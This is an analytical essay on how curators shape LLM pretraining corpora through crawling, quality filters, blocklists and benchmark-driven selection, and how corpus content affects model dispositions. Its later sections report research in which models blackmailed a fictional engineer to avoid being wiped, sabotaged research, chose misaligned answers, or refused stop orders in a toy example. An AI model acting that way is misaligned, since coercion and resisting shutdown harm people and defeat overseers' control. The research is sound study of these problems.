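Curators decide which pages to copy into a corpus, which copies to discard and how often to repeat the rest. Nobody else makes these decisions for the corpus as a whole, and governments and search companies can affect it only by changing the web. According to the last of the four answers, these decisions make curators the corpus's authors. The strength of that answer depends on how much curators really decide at each step, starting with the crawl.

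### How Common Crawl picks its pages

Most curators begin with Common Crawl's archive, so its staff have already made some choices for them. In *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, Baack (2024) drew on mid-2023 interviews with Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer, and on its website, mailing list and past statements. Both were unsure how large the web is. The engineer said it was "absolutely not true" that the archive contains the entire web, and the director called the archive an "academic sampling".

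Common Crawl used to rely on lists of addresses that other companies donated. Since 2017 it has chosen pages almost automatically, by ranking domains according to their harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily one can reach a domain by following links from other domains. For a domain x,

H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x)

where the sum runs over every other domain y, and d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from y to x. A domain one link away adds 1, a domain two links away adds a half, and a domain with no route to x adds nothing.

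Suppose the web has only five domains. A newspaper, a forum and a shop each link to an encyclopedia, which links back to the newspaper. The forum also links to an accordion site, which links back to the forum. None of the others links to the shop. The last column shows what happens if the encyclopedia adds a link to the accordion site.

| Domain | Harmonic centrality | After the new link |
|---|---|---|
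| Encyclopedia | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1/2 = 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Newspaper | 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Accordion site | 1.00 | 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 3.00 |
| Forum | 1.00 | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 2.17 |
| Shop | 0 | 0 |

At first the newspaper and the accordion site each have one incoming link, but the newspaper scores more than twice as high because its link comes from a domain that the others can easily reach. One new link from the encyclopedia then triples the accordion site's score and puts it ahead of the newspaper. The forum's score also more than doubles, although it gets no new links.

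Baack explains that a higher score makes Common Crawl more likely to visit a domain and to copy more of its pages. It still copies only a sample of each site, so a crawl contains some Wikipedia articles but not all. It gives extra priority to pages that are new or that it has not visited recently. In August 2023, it selected addresses from a database of 25 billion to fill a monthly quota of about three billion. The minimum score depends on the quota. Common Crawl's director thought that a crawl ten times larger would reach further down the rankings and bring in more junk.

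People who add links to their websites for their own reasons therefore do most of the selecting. Common Crawl's staff chose the formula and the size of the quota. They preferred harmonic centrality to other measures because they found it better at avoiding spam, but it also makes the sites of any group that well-connected sites seldom link to less likely to be crawled. Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024) makes this point about communities that are marginal online. The archive also leans towards English, partly because the crawler runs on computers in the United States and multilingual sites tend to send it their English pages.

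Common Crawl avoids judging what pages say. It keeps hate speech, for example, because researchers may want to measure how common it is. The director told Baack that anyone who wants to change a language model's behaviour should do so "at the point of use, not at the point of ingestion". Common Crawl makes an exception for spam, because networks of junk pages that link to one another can trap a crawler and, if nobody noticed, might supply most of a crawl. Staff watch for these networks and intervene manually, so even an organisation that prefers not to curate has decided that some pages are not worth collecting.

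### Sites that keep the crawler out

Common Crawl follows robots.txt, so a site's owner can block its crawler however highly Common Crawl ranks the site. Facebook has kept it out for years, and *The New York Times* now blocks it from most or all of its pages. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 9.5 per cent of the million most visited websites were excluding the crawler entirely by September 2025.

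These refusals are politically uneven. Among 3,668 news outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated, 58.0 per cent of the politically neutral ones blocked OpenAI's GPTBot, compared with 19.6 per cent of left-leaning outlets and 4.1 per cent of right-leaning ones. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also looked at some 15,000 domains whose links registered Democrats and Republicans had shared on Twitter. Of the domains that both parties' supporters shared, 18.5 per cent blocked GPTBot, compared with only about 7 per cent of those that mainly one party's supporters shared. The pattern was similar for Common Crawl's own crawler, though in September 2022 the two groups of domains had blocked it at almost equal rates.

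In FineWeb, a cleaned English corpus made from Common Crawl, the share of tokens from these one-sided domains rose over the same period, from 27.7 per cent in 2020 to 31.0 per cent in 2025. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that the refusals caused the rise, and one-sided sites may have published more. But they point out that a developer could correct for the refusals by sampling the remaining sites differently. A curator who knows this and leaves the balance unchanged is therefore making a choice.

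### What a quality filter learns from its examples

Filters remove far more of the web than refusals do. A curator usually builds one by collecting examples of good text and training a classifier to tell them from random web pages. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3. Their good examples were 240 million words drawn equally from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and OpenWebText, a corpus of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They contrasted these with 240 million words from Common Crawl.

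Their classifier gives every word or short phrase a weight, adds up the weights for a page, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + Σ wⱼxⱼ))

Here xⱼ is how often phrase j occurs in the page, wⱼ is its weight, and b is a constant. Roughly, training gives a positive weight to phrases that are more common in the good examples and a negative weight to phrases that are more common elsewhere. Suppose b is 0, "according to" has a weight of 1.0, "century" 0.9, "sorry" −0.4 and "I" −0.6. A page that uses each of the first two once has a total of 1.9 and a score of 0.87. If the forum answer about apologies uses each of the last two once, its total is −1.0 and its score is 0.27, and neither calculation takes into account whether the page is correct.

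Gururangan and colleagues tested whose writing such a filter keeps by applying theirs to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Articles from larger schools, and from schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas, scored higher on average. Each effect was small. Average scores were about one percentage point higher where local house prices were twice as high, or where the share of adults with degrees was 17 percentage points higher. Together, these characteristics explained only about 14 per cent of the variation between schools, though the differences add up for a poor, rural school where few parents went to university.

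An article's subject mattered much more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than pieces about food, and pieces about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5.

The scores also had little to do with other measures of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news sites scored about the same. For English exam essays, the exam question predicted the score far better than the examiner's mark did. Pulitzer-winning poems and plays scored below fan fiction. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that no corpus is truly general-purpose, because any choice of good examples favours some kinds of language over others.

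A different set of examples gives different results. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, collected 10.3 million websites that had an "about" page and used those pages to work out who had made each site and where. They then ran ten filters from earlier projects on another page from each site. Six measured quality and four detected English.

Suppose a developer keeps only the highest-scoring tenth of these pages. A classifier trained on pages linked on Reddit would keep 43 per cent of game developers' pages, while one trained on Wikipedia would keep 33 per cent of sopranos' pages and 31 per cent of composers'. If the developer instead removed only the lowest-scoring tenth, home inspectors would lose 31 per cent of their pages with the first classifier and 20 per cent with the second. A curator who chooses Wikipedia as a standard probably doesn't intend to favour sopranos'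 pages, but the choice still has that effect.

Some results did not fit the expectation that filters favour polish and wealth. Lucy and colleagues expected text by organisations to outscore text by individuals, but found the opposite. They also found no significant link between a country's wealth and its scores. One language filter, probably unintentionally, was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with Eastern Asia as pages associated with Northern Europe, even though every page in the study had already passed a test for English. Some of the pages associated with Eastern Asia also contained text in another language, and others contained names of products, people or places that the filter misidentified as another language.

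### A borrowed list of bad words

The team behind C4 filtered more simply, discarding every page that contained any word on the public list of obscene words it had adopted unchanged. According to Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, the team considered it an immense responsibility to decide what counts as harmful content.

Volunteers had compiled the list mainly with pornography in mind. *An archival perspective on pretraining data* (Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues, 2024) summarises a later investigation, which found that the list did not effectively remove harmful language. It also removed a disproportionate amount of text that mentioned sexual minorities or was written in the English of Black and Hispanic Americans.

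We can calculate the scale of this for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules that many Black Americans speak, from figures in *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025). Without the word list, C4 has 395 million documents, of which a classifier labelled 447,032 as African American Language. With the list, it has 365 million, of which the classifier labelled 280,604. The list therefore removed about 8 per cent of all documents but 37 per cent of those labelled African American Language.

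The second figure is approximate because the classifier made many mistakes. When three native speakers checked a sample of the documents it picked out, they found features of African American Language in fewer than half. Some of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

The list also removed more text than the document count suggests. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, gives C4's size as 300 gigabytes with the list applied and 380 without it, so the list removed about a fifth of the text. The discarded pages must have been longer than average, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. Other people wrote the list, but the C4 team decided to discard a whole page if it contained one listed word.

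More recent filters have not removed the imbalance. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters on web pages and found that 13 were more likely to discard African American Language than the English of white Americans. The pages in African American Language were about a third shorter on average, which may account for some of the difference, since some filters score longer documents higher. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text, which is surprising given Wikipedia's own style.

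### Writing down what the corpus should contain

Curators can also say directly what they want. To make FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face had a large language model score half a million snippets of FineWeb for educational quality, from 0 to 5. As Bouchaud and Ramaciotti recount, it then trained a smaller model to score hundreds of millions of snippets, and kept those that scored at least 3. To get the first scores, someone had to write a prompt telling the language model what to look for.

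This is the clearest case so far of someone meeting the condition of design. Hugging Face's team described the kind of text they wanted, and the corpus has that character as a result. They can explain why FineWeb-Edu has so many encyclopedia-style articles and so few product pages. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) had a more specific aim and used its own blocklist, with terms such as "Superintelligence" and "The Terminator", to remove text about AI systems that turn against people.

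But a prompt about educational quality covers only one property of a text. Of the corpora that Deas and colleagues examined, FineWeb-Edu had the smallest share of documents in African American Language, at about one in 110,000. Probably no one at Hugging Face asked for that. How the language model applied the word "educational" also depended on its own training, so the people who wrote and selected its training text influenced the scores too.

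A corpus's educational score can rise while the corpus gets worse in some other way. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the share of FineWeb that would qualify for FineWeb-Edu grew from an average of 8.3 per cent before 2022 to 9.7 per cent since. But between 2020 and 2025, the share of FineWeb from news outlets rated high for factual reporting fell from 0.46 to 0.26 per cent. A curator who looked only at educational scores would have missed that decline.

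Mixture weights are a more direct choice, since the curator sets a number, but curators often copy that number from one another. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) took a mixture from earlier projects, with 67 per cent of the text from Common Crawl and 33 per cent from sources such as Wikipedia, books and code, and tested it with several filtered versions of Common Crawl. Adding the extra sources to C4, one of those versions, raised a model's average score on a set of standard tests from 23.7 to 25.9, but adding them to the best-filtered version lowered it from 31.1 to 29.9. The right weights therefore depend on the filter, and weights copied from an earlier model may have helped that model only because its data was poorly filtered. Convention can also decide which sources go in. Baack reports that BigScience, a large research collaboration, included Common Crawl in its corpus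 partly because leaving it out would have made its model hard to compare with others.

### The argument from selection and arrangement

The case for curators resembles the case for an anthology's editor:

1. A person who chooses the parts of a collection and their proportions, without following a rule that settles the matter, is the author of its arrangement.
2. Curators can turn the same crawl into very different corpora, so no rule settles the matter.
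3. Contributors and platforms affect what is on the web, but only curators decide what goes into the corpus.
4. So curators are the authors of the corpus's arrangement.

There is good evidence for the second premise. Applied to the same pages, the FineWeb-Edu filter produces a corpus with more than twice the share of encyclopedia-style articles that the DCLM-fastText filter does. Desai and colleagues show that curators have also treated offensive language in very different ways. OpenAI used a blocklist for WebText, the corpus used to train GPT-2. The makers of The Pile mostly described the offensive text and left it in. BigScience removed documents with a high proportion of flagged terms, using a separate list for each language. The Allen Institute used different filters for different sources in Dolma. Choices like these would easily pass the minimal creativity test that the telephone directory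 failed in *Feist*.

Desai and colleagues compare this work with appraisal, the archivists' term for judging whether a document is worth keeping. Archivists once thought of themselves as neutral custodians, but historians who went looking for the lives of ordinary or marginalised people found the records missing. Archivists came to see that their decisions about what to keep affected what anyone could later know. Desai and colleagues argue that a small set of people now has a similar power over what language models learn, and that most of them say much less than archivists do about how and why they use it.

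The comparison is good evidence that curators have power, but weaker evidence that they are authors. Nobody calls an archivist an archive's author. Archivists have traditionally followed a principle called *respect des fonds*, keeping records in their original order rather than imposing their own. Curators, by contrast, break up websites, delete passages and repeat the pages they like, which makes them more like editors than archivists.

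Curators' frequent reliance on other people's decisions is a bigger problem for the argument. Common Crawl relies on whoever adds links, C4's team relied on a list of obscene words made by volunteers, and the designers of several quality filters relied on Reddit users' votes. A librarian who buys every novel that wins a prize does the same, but she still has some claim to have authored her collection because she decided which prizes to trust. Curators have a similar claim. It is weaker if they also use a rule to choose whom to rely on, and the makers of one of the best-known open corpora did almost exactly that.

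### Sixteen readers and a benchmark

Li and colleagues wanted to know which ways of selecting text work best. This had been hard to settle because researchers usually changed the model and the training method along with the data, so Li and colleagues kept everything but the data the same. Participants in their project select text from a pool of up to 240 trillion tokens, train a model of a set size by a set recipe, and test it on 53 tasks. The main result is the CORE score, an average over 22 of those tasks, scaled so that random guessing earns 0 and perfect answers earn 100.

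The project amounts to a rule for choosing a filter. If D(f) is the text that filter f keeps, M is the model that results from training on it, and S is the model's score, then a curator who follows the rule picks

f* = the filter f with the highest S(M(D(f)))

Following the rule takes fairly little compute, because corpora that do well with small models tend to do well with larger ones. Across ten selection methods, the scores of the smallest models had a correlation of 0.84 with those of models with seventeen times as many parameters.

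Li and colleagues used the rule to decide what their classifier should treat as good text. The table gives CORE scores for models of about seven billion parameters, each trained on the best-scoring tenth of the same pages.

| Examples of good text | CORE score |
|---|---|
| Instructions with answers, plus "Explain Like I'm Five" | 41.0 |
| A mixture like the one for GPT-3 | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
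| Pages linked on Reddit | 34.7 |

Li and colleagues chose the Reddit forum's answers and the instructions because they led to a better score, though an editor with a free hand might well have picked Wikipedia over the forum. They discarded 90 per cent of the pages because keeping the top 15 or 20 per cent scored worse. They also tried keeping the pages with the highest PageRank, Google's link-based measure of importance. In a test with smaller models, that scored lower than using no such filter (26.1 against 27.5), so the kind of evidence that helps a crawler avoid spam did not help here.

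They then tested whether people could do better by reading the documents. Sixteen graduate students and professors of AI judged 499 random documents as good or bad for training a language model. Three people judged each document, and the majority decided. The instructions included some examples and a link to the tasks the models would be tested on. A recipe for noodles with shiitake mushrooms and a wordy article on whether to buy a travel book counted as good, and a notice about a telephone prayer line counted as bad.

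Li and colleagues compared these verdicts with the scores that various filters gave the same documents. They used ROC-AUC, the probability that a filter scores a randomly chosen good document above a randomly chosen bad one, so random guessing would get 50 per cent. AskLLM, which prompts a language model to judge whether a document would be useful for training, agreed best with the readers, at about 82 per cent. But the model trained on its selection had a CORE score of only about 28.5. Several classifiers of the kind in the table agreed less well with the readers, at about 73 per cent, but produced models that scored over 31. The best and worst of these classifiers agreed with the readers about equally well.

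The readers' judgement may still have had some value, because AskLLM did slightly better than using no such filter (28.6 against 27.5). The models had only about 1.4 billion parameters, and the readers agreed with one another only 71 per cent of the time. The readers were also trying to predict which documents would help with the tasks, rather than choosing ones they admired, so the experiment didn't measure whether their taste was good. Li and colleagues suspect that people choose too narrow a range of documents, but they did not test this.

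Still, the experiment gives curators a strong reason not to trust their own reading. A curator who wants high scores should train a model on the output of each filter and keep the filter whose model scores highest, even if she dislikes the text it selects. She would then be like an editor told to print the hundred best-selling poems in order of sales. He may work hard, but sales determine both the poems and their order, so he has nothing to choose, just as Rural had nothing to choose about the order of its alphabetical directory.

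### Whether choosing the benchmark restores authorship

The curator still has to think of the filters that the rule ranks. Li and colleagues describe their use of instructions and the forum's answers as novel, and they did not get the idea from a benchmark. More importantly, the curator has to choose the benchmark. If the editor picked the rule about best-selling poems himself because he wanted a popular book, then he designed its popularity even though he chose none of the poems.

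This defence works for the qualities that a benchmark measures. Li and colleagues chose tasks that test reading, general knowledge and common sense, and they got a corpus that is good for teaching them. Their models did worse at code and mathematics than at language, which they attribute to their focus on language in the first version. A reader can trace the corpus's weakness in mathematics to a decision that they made and explained.

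But curators don't always choose tasks because they care about what the tasks measure. The CORE score uses its 22 tasks because they give steady results even for small models. Li and colleagues also used MMLU, a set of exam questions in academic subjects, because so many other developers report it. The people who wrote these tests were mostly trying to compare models and had no particular corpus in mind. When curators choose a test for such reasons, their choice can shape much of a corpus without expressing much of a view on what should be in it.

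Benchmarks also leave out some kinds of text. MMLU comes from academic exams, and HellaSwag, another common test, draws on captions that describe videos. Deas and colleagues argue that such tests are unlikely to contain African American Language, which gives developers little incentive to keep it in their corpora. They did not measure the size of this effect, but the reasoning is sound. A curator who discards text that no test covers will see no fall in the score, so nothing prompts her to reconsider.

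Suppose the librarian stops buying prize-winning novels and instead buys whichever books raise local pupils' marks in a reading exam. She has still designed part of the collection by choosing the exam. But if the exam has no questions on history, the history shelves will hold whatever her rule happens to leave there, and she can explain how those books arrived even though she can't say she wanted them.

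The toy corpus shows how the same thing can happen to a disposition. Its seven obedient robots come from manuals and its three refusals from novels. A curator compares a filter that removes the novels with one that keeps everything, using a test of grammar and general knowledge. The model trained on everything scores a point higher, so she keeps the novels, and her model refuses three times in ten when someone orders a robot to stop. She had full control over the corpus but never considered whether robots should stop when told to. If she had added enough test items about this, the first filter might have won, and she would have chosen the model's obedience deliberately.

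## Tracing a model's dispositions back to the corpus

The toy model never refuses when it is retrained without the novels, which shows that its refusals came from them. In principle, we can learn what any part of a corpus contributes to a model's behaviour in the same way, by asking what the model would do if that part had been different.

### The counterfactual test

Let A(D) be the model that results from training on corpus D, and let B be the rate at which a model does something, such as refusing an order to stop. If D′ is the same corpus with one part removed or replaced, the effect of that part is

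effect = B(A(D)) − B(A(D′))

Deleting the novels lowers the refusal rate from 3/10 to 0, so their effect is 0.3. Deleting a single refusal leaves two refusals in nine sentences, so its effect is 3/10 − 2/9, or about 0.08. Three such effects add up to only 0.23, so testing the sentences one at a time underestimates their combined effect.

A curator can run this test on her own decisions by training one model for each filter, as Li and colleagues did. Platforms are harder to test, because nobody can recreate the web as it would have been without Google. Researchers can still add or delete the kind of text that a platform or government brings about, as in the experiment with scripted Chinese newspaper articles. The test identifies causes, but someone can cause a feature of a work without being its author, as Chuck Close's printers did.

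At about $35,000 a run, the cost of the small models in *Alignment Pretraining*, retraining without each of the 3.15 billion web documents behind Olmo 3 in turn would cost about $110 trillion. Among the approximations that researchers use instead are influence functions. For a document z and an output q, the usual formula is

influence = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where each ∇L is the direction in which the loss on that text changes fastest as the parameters change, and H describes how the loss curves around the trained model. Roughly, a document scores highly if training on it pushes the parameters in a direction that makes the output more probable.

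Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested these estimates by retraining models. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus minus every sentence that used a certain grammatical pattern or bore on a certain fact, to confirm that those sentences had taught the pattern or fact. They then checked whether influence functions gave those sentences high scores. On average the high-scoring sentences were relevant, but many did not contain the pattern or fact itself. The models were tiny by current standards, trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens.

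Sindlinger and colleagues also recount an earlier experiment in which researchers removed all phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a corpus. The model still learned to accept such phrases by generalising from related ones. Deleting the obvious source of a disposition can therefore leave the disposition in place, so a negative result is hard to interpret.

### Why a resemblance is not enough

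Looking for text that resembles the behaviour takes far fewer resources. If a model's output reads like a film villain's lines and its corpus contains many film villains, those villains seem the obvious explanation. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested an explanation of this kind.

In emergent misalignment, a developer trains a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, and the model begins to misbehave on unrelated subjects. Researchers studying this in four open models found features, or patterns of internal activity, that correspond to villainous or manipulative characters. Strengthening one of these features in a well-behaved model made 62 per cent of its answers misaligned.

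The researchers then searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most strongly, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful power. But when they trained models further on these documents, the models did not reliably become misaligned. Training on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material did cause misalignment, so something about the form of the text mattered as well as its subject.

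This result doesn't rule out the stories as a cause. Briefly training a finished model on a selection of them is unlike pretraining, where millions of such pages might together have an effect that the selection didn't. The documents also came from an open corpus used in place of the models' own undisclosed training data. But without the training test, the match between the stories and the features would have looked convincing.

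In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), researchers used influence scores to pick examples of bad advice that made models more or less misaligned on retraining. They also rated the examples for how wrong and how assertive they were. These ratings correlated somewhat with the influence scores, but choosing examples by the ratings worked less well than choosing them by the scores. The researchers could not explain what made the influential examples influential.

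### Four models with different text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining*, by Cameron Tice and colleagues at Geodesic Research and elsewhere, is the most direct use of the counterfactual test on conduct. It tests whether models behave badly partly because so much of what people write about AI describes it behaving badly. The researchers compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. They pretrained the models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then used another 50 billion tokens, with longer and higher-quality documents, in a second stage called midtraining.

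The researchers trained the first model on ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out most pages about AI and repeated some of the remaining pages to fill the gap. For the third, they added synthetic documents to the ordinary text in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and chooses badly, and for the fourth, they added documents in which it chooses well. Language models wrote these documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the training text, in styles such as news articles, research papers, lectures and science fiction.

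To measure behaviour, Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, an AI designing its successor must decide whether to make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Claude based 2,671 questions on articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety. The synthetic documents covered the same scenarios as these questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. Claude based the other 1,503 questions on a textbook, and the researchers wrote no documents for those. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer before any post-training.

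| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook questions. The bad examples raised the rate a little on the scenarios they covered and made no difference elsewhere.

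### What the questions and the filter measured

A model guessing between two answers would be wrong half the time. The researchers asked each question with the answers in both orders, so a habit of picking the first would not improve its score. The ordinary model's 45 per cent and the third model's 51 per cent are both close to what guessing would produce, so they are weak evidence that either model preferred to misbehave. The fourth model's 9 and 6 per cent are strong evidence that it had learned which answer an AI was supposed to give.

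The questions separate obviously good conduct from obviously bad. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned answer less than 1 per cent of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99 per cent of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. But that result also shows a weakness in the questions, since GPT-5.2 could evidently give either kind of answer on instruction. Multiple-choice questions also don't show how a model would act over many steps with access to tools, which models of the size studied do too poorly to test. Tice and colleagues accept that they measured what a model is inclined to choose, not what it would carry out.

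The filter is also imprecise. It removed 9.3 per cent of the pretraining documents and 7.9 per cent of the midtraining documents. It excluded any page that contained certain terms, such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "large language models", or that contained both a word like "robot" and a word like "kills" or "dangerous". The researchers preferred removing too much to removing too little, and the discarded documents include a news report on military ethics and a podcast transcript that mostly advertises a course on networking.

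The fall from 45 to 31 per cent therefore came from removing all of this at once and repeating other pages in its place. Removing frightening stories about AI may account for it, but so might removing technical pages on machine learning or news about the armed forces. The filtered model also did worse on a separate personality test, scoring higher than the ordinary one for traits such as psychopathy, perhaps because it had learned so little about what an AI system is that its answers were closer to random.

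Each condition also had only one training run, so nobody knows how much the rates would vary if the researchers repeated it. Variation between runs could explain a rise from 45 to 51 per cent, but is unlikely to explain a drop from 45 to 9.

### What survives post-training

Developers would not release a commercial model in this state, so Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, with about two million example conversations followed by some 260,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. They then asked the article questions again, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The ordinary model chose the misaligned answer 34 per cent of the time, the filtered model 28 per cent and the model with good examples 9 per cent.

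The model trained on bad examples does not fit the pattern. After post-training, it chose the misaligned answer only 21 per cent of the time, less often than the model trained without them. The researchers suggest that a model that learns early to represent bad behaviour clearly may be easier to train out of it. Other work on toxic text supports this idea, but the researchers did not test it themselves.

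They also trained versions with less than a tenth as much synthetic text, which appeared only in midtraining or only in a final stage of a billion tokens. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to the article questions before and after post-training. For comparison, the ordinary model's rate fell from 45 to 34 per cent.

| When the text was added | Misbehaving AI | Well-behaved AI |
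|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 51% → 21% | 9% → 9% |
| Midtraining only | 67% → 42% | 6% → 14% |
| Final stage only | 74% → 43% | 1% → 9% |

Bad examples introduced late pushed the rate of misaligned answers well above chance and left the model worse than the ordinary one even after post-training. So bad examples can do lasting harm, depending on when the model gets them. The researchers could not explain one result, from the model that had bad examples from the start. Its rate of misaligned answers dropped sharply at the beginning of midtraining, although the share of bad examples had not changed.

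A smaller amount of the same material had a larger immediate effect when it came last. The order of a corpus therefore helps determine the model's behaviour, which matters for the question of authorship because only the developer chooses that order.

The differences also survived another 728 million tokens of unrelated training on multiple-choice questions and Python code. But they did not prevent emergent misalignment. All four models, including the one with good examples, became broadly misaligned after a little training on reckless medical, financial or sporting advice. Pretraining may still affect how far such damage spreads. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used a small artificial world in which the researchers could control the whole corpus. As they raised the share of one kind of data from about a third to all of it, the ratio of later misbehaviour on other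 tasks to misbehaviour on the task that had caused it rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. They considered the same experiment in natural language too expensive to run.

### Why Claude blackmailed a fictional engineer

In one of Anthropic's tests, a model handling a fictional company's email learns that an employee is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Anthropic's commercial Claude 4 models sometimes threatened to expose him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three possible origins of this behaviour. Anthropic's training in good conduct might have accidentally rewarded it, training for other abilities might have generalised badly, or the safety training might have had gaps, so that in an unfamiliar situation the model reverted to its pretraining prior.

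They now think the third explanation is largely right. Nearly all of the safety training was ordinary chat without tools, while the test put the model in charge of an email account. They think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 had the opportunity to sabotage cancer research. It behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude. Safety training had apparently linked good conduct to a character called Claude, and the model relied on something else when playing other characters.

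They then tried to change the prior itself. Before teaching a base model to chat, they trained it on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave) and on stories about well-behaved AIs. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefits of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for good results.

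The evidence against the other two explanations is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues point out that even a model trained without the special documents became better behaved during reinforcement learning. But that run used only tasks meant to teach harmlessness, so it provides little evidence about whether training for other abilities, such as coding, had done any damage.

The fall to 19 per cent also does not show where the behaviour came from. The experiment establishes that the prior affects blackmail and that a developer can change it, but a developer can do so without knowing the prior's source. Kutasov and colleagues believe the model most likely learned its expectations from science fiction, but they did not remove any science fiction from the corpus and train again. Thrillers about human blackmailers, news stories and research papers on dangerous AI are all possible sources, and a public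 dispute over who was to blame for the blackmail has not settled the question.

Another of their results makes it harder to infer a fault's origin from what fixes it. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 ordinary post-training, with no new documents about AI, on just three million tokens of conversations in which a user has an ethical dilemma and Claude gives thoughtful advice. Misbehaviour across three tests like the one with the email account fell from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent. Fixing a fault with documents therefore doesn't prove that documents caused it, since by the same reasoning conversations would have caused it too.

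It is unclear which feature of the added text changes a model's dispositions. Stories helped Claude, but Tice and colleagues had little success with fiction. They added about 880 million tokens of stories with kind AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a loyal AI companion, but these helped far less than documents about the kinds of decision in the test. Their models were much smaller than Claude, which may explain the difference. Kutasov and colleagues say they are uncertain what such stories need to contain.

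### Separating pretraining from post-training

An easier way to look for the origin of a disposition is to hold one stage of training fixed and vary the other. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, did this for cognitive biases, the systematic errors that psychologists study in people. One is anchoring. People tend to allocate a larger share of a budget if someone first asks them whether the share should be more than 74 per cent.

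One study used two open base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the two sets of example instructions that the models' developers had used to turn them into assistants. It trained each base model on both sets, three times per set with different random seeds. It then measured 32 biases by comparing answers to a neutral prompt with answers to one designed to trigger the bias, and examined which models had similar biases.

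Models from the same base resembled each other more than models with the same instructions. Sorting the models by base scored 0.104 on a standard measure of how well items fit their groups, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no real grouping. Sorting by instructions scored 0.028, and sorting at random scored 0.014. Itzhak and colleagues saw the same pattern in models others had made from Llama 2 and Mistral.

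A score of 0.104 is still low, so the groups overlap a great deal. Because the two base models differ in size and architecture as well as corpus, the experiment can show that these biases arise mainly before post-training, but not that they come from the training text. Showing that would require pretraining the same architecture on different corpora, as Tice and colleagues did. Itzhak and colleagues ruled this out as too costly.

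Pretraining can even influence the scores used in post-training. Developers often train a reward model, which scores answers in place of a human judge, and they usually build it from an existing language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. For a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, one built from Gemma gave its highest scores to forms of "Love" and one built from Llama to forms of "Freedom", though the same developer had trained both on the same human preferences. In further experiments, more preference data narrowed such differences but did not easily remove them. Here too, the base models differ in more than their corpora.

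Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, followed the smaller Olmo 3 model through every stage of its training. They asked it for 4,442 arbitrary choices, such as a random popular butterfly, 30 times each. They then put each request into 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They called a bias deep when p, the favourite's share of direct answers, was above 0.65 and p × r was above 0.40, where r is the favourite's share of answers in the everyday situations. They called a bias shallow when it met only the first condition.

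After its first round of post-training, the model named the monarch butterfly every time it was asked directly and 93 per cent of the time in the new situations, so this bias is deep. It gave 42 as its random number in 73 per cent of cases, but in only 13 per cent when the number was for something like a raffle ticket. Only deep biases count as dispositions here.

| Stage of training | Deep biases | Shallow biases |
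|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| After example conversations | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After all post-training | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Most deep bias existed before post-training, but shallow bias grew almost fivefold during it. Vo and colleagues also searched the example conversations for the sources of individual answers. They found one in which the assistant picks a monarch butterfly, but the base model had already preferred that answer. Most biases had no single example as their source and probably came from patterns spread over many texts.

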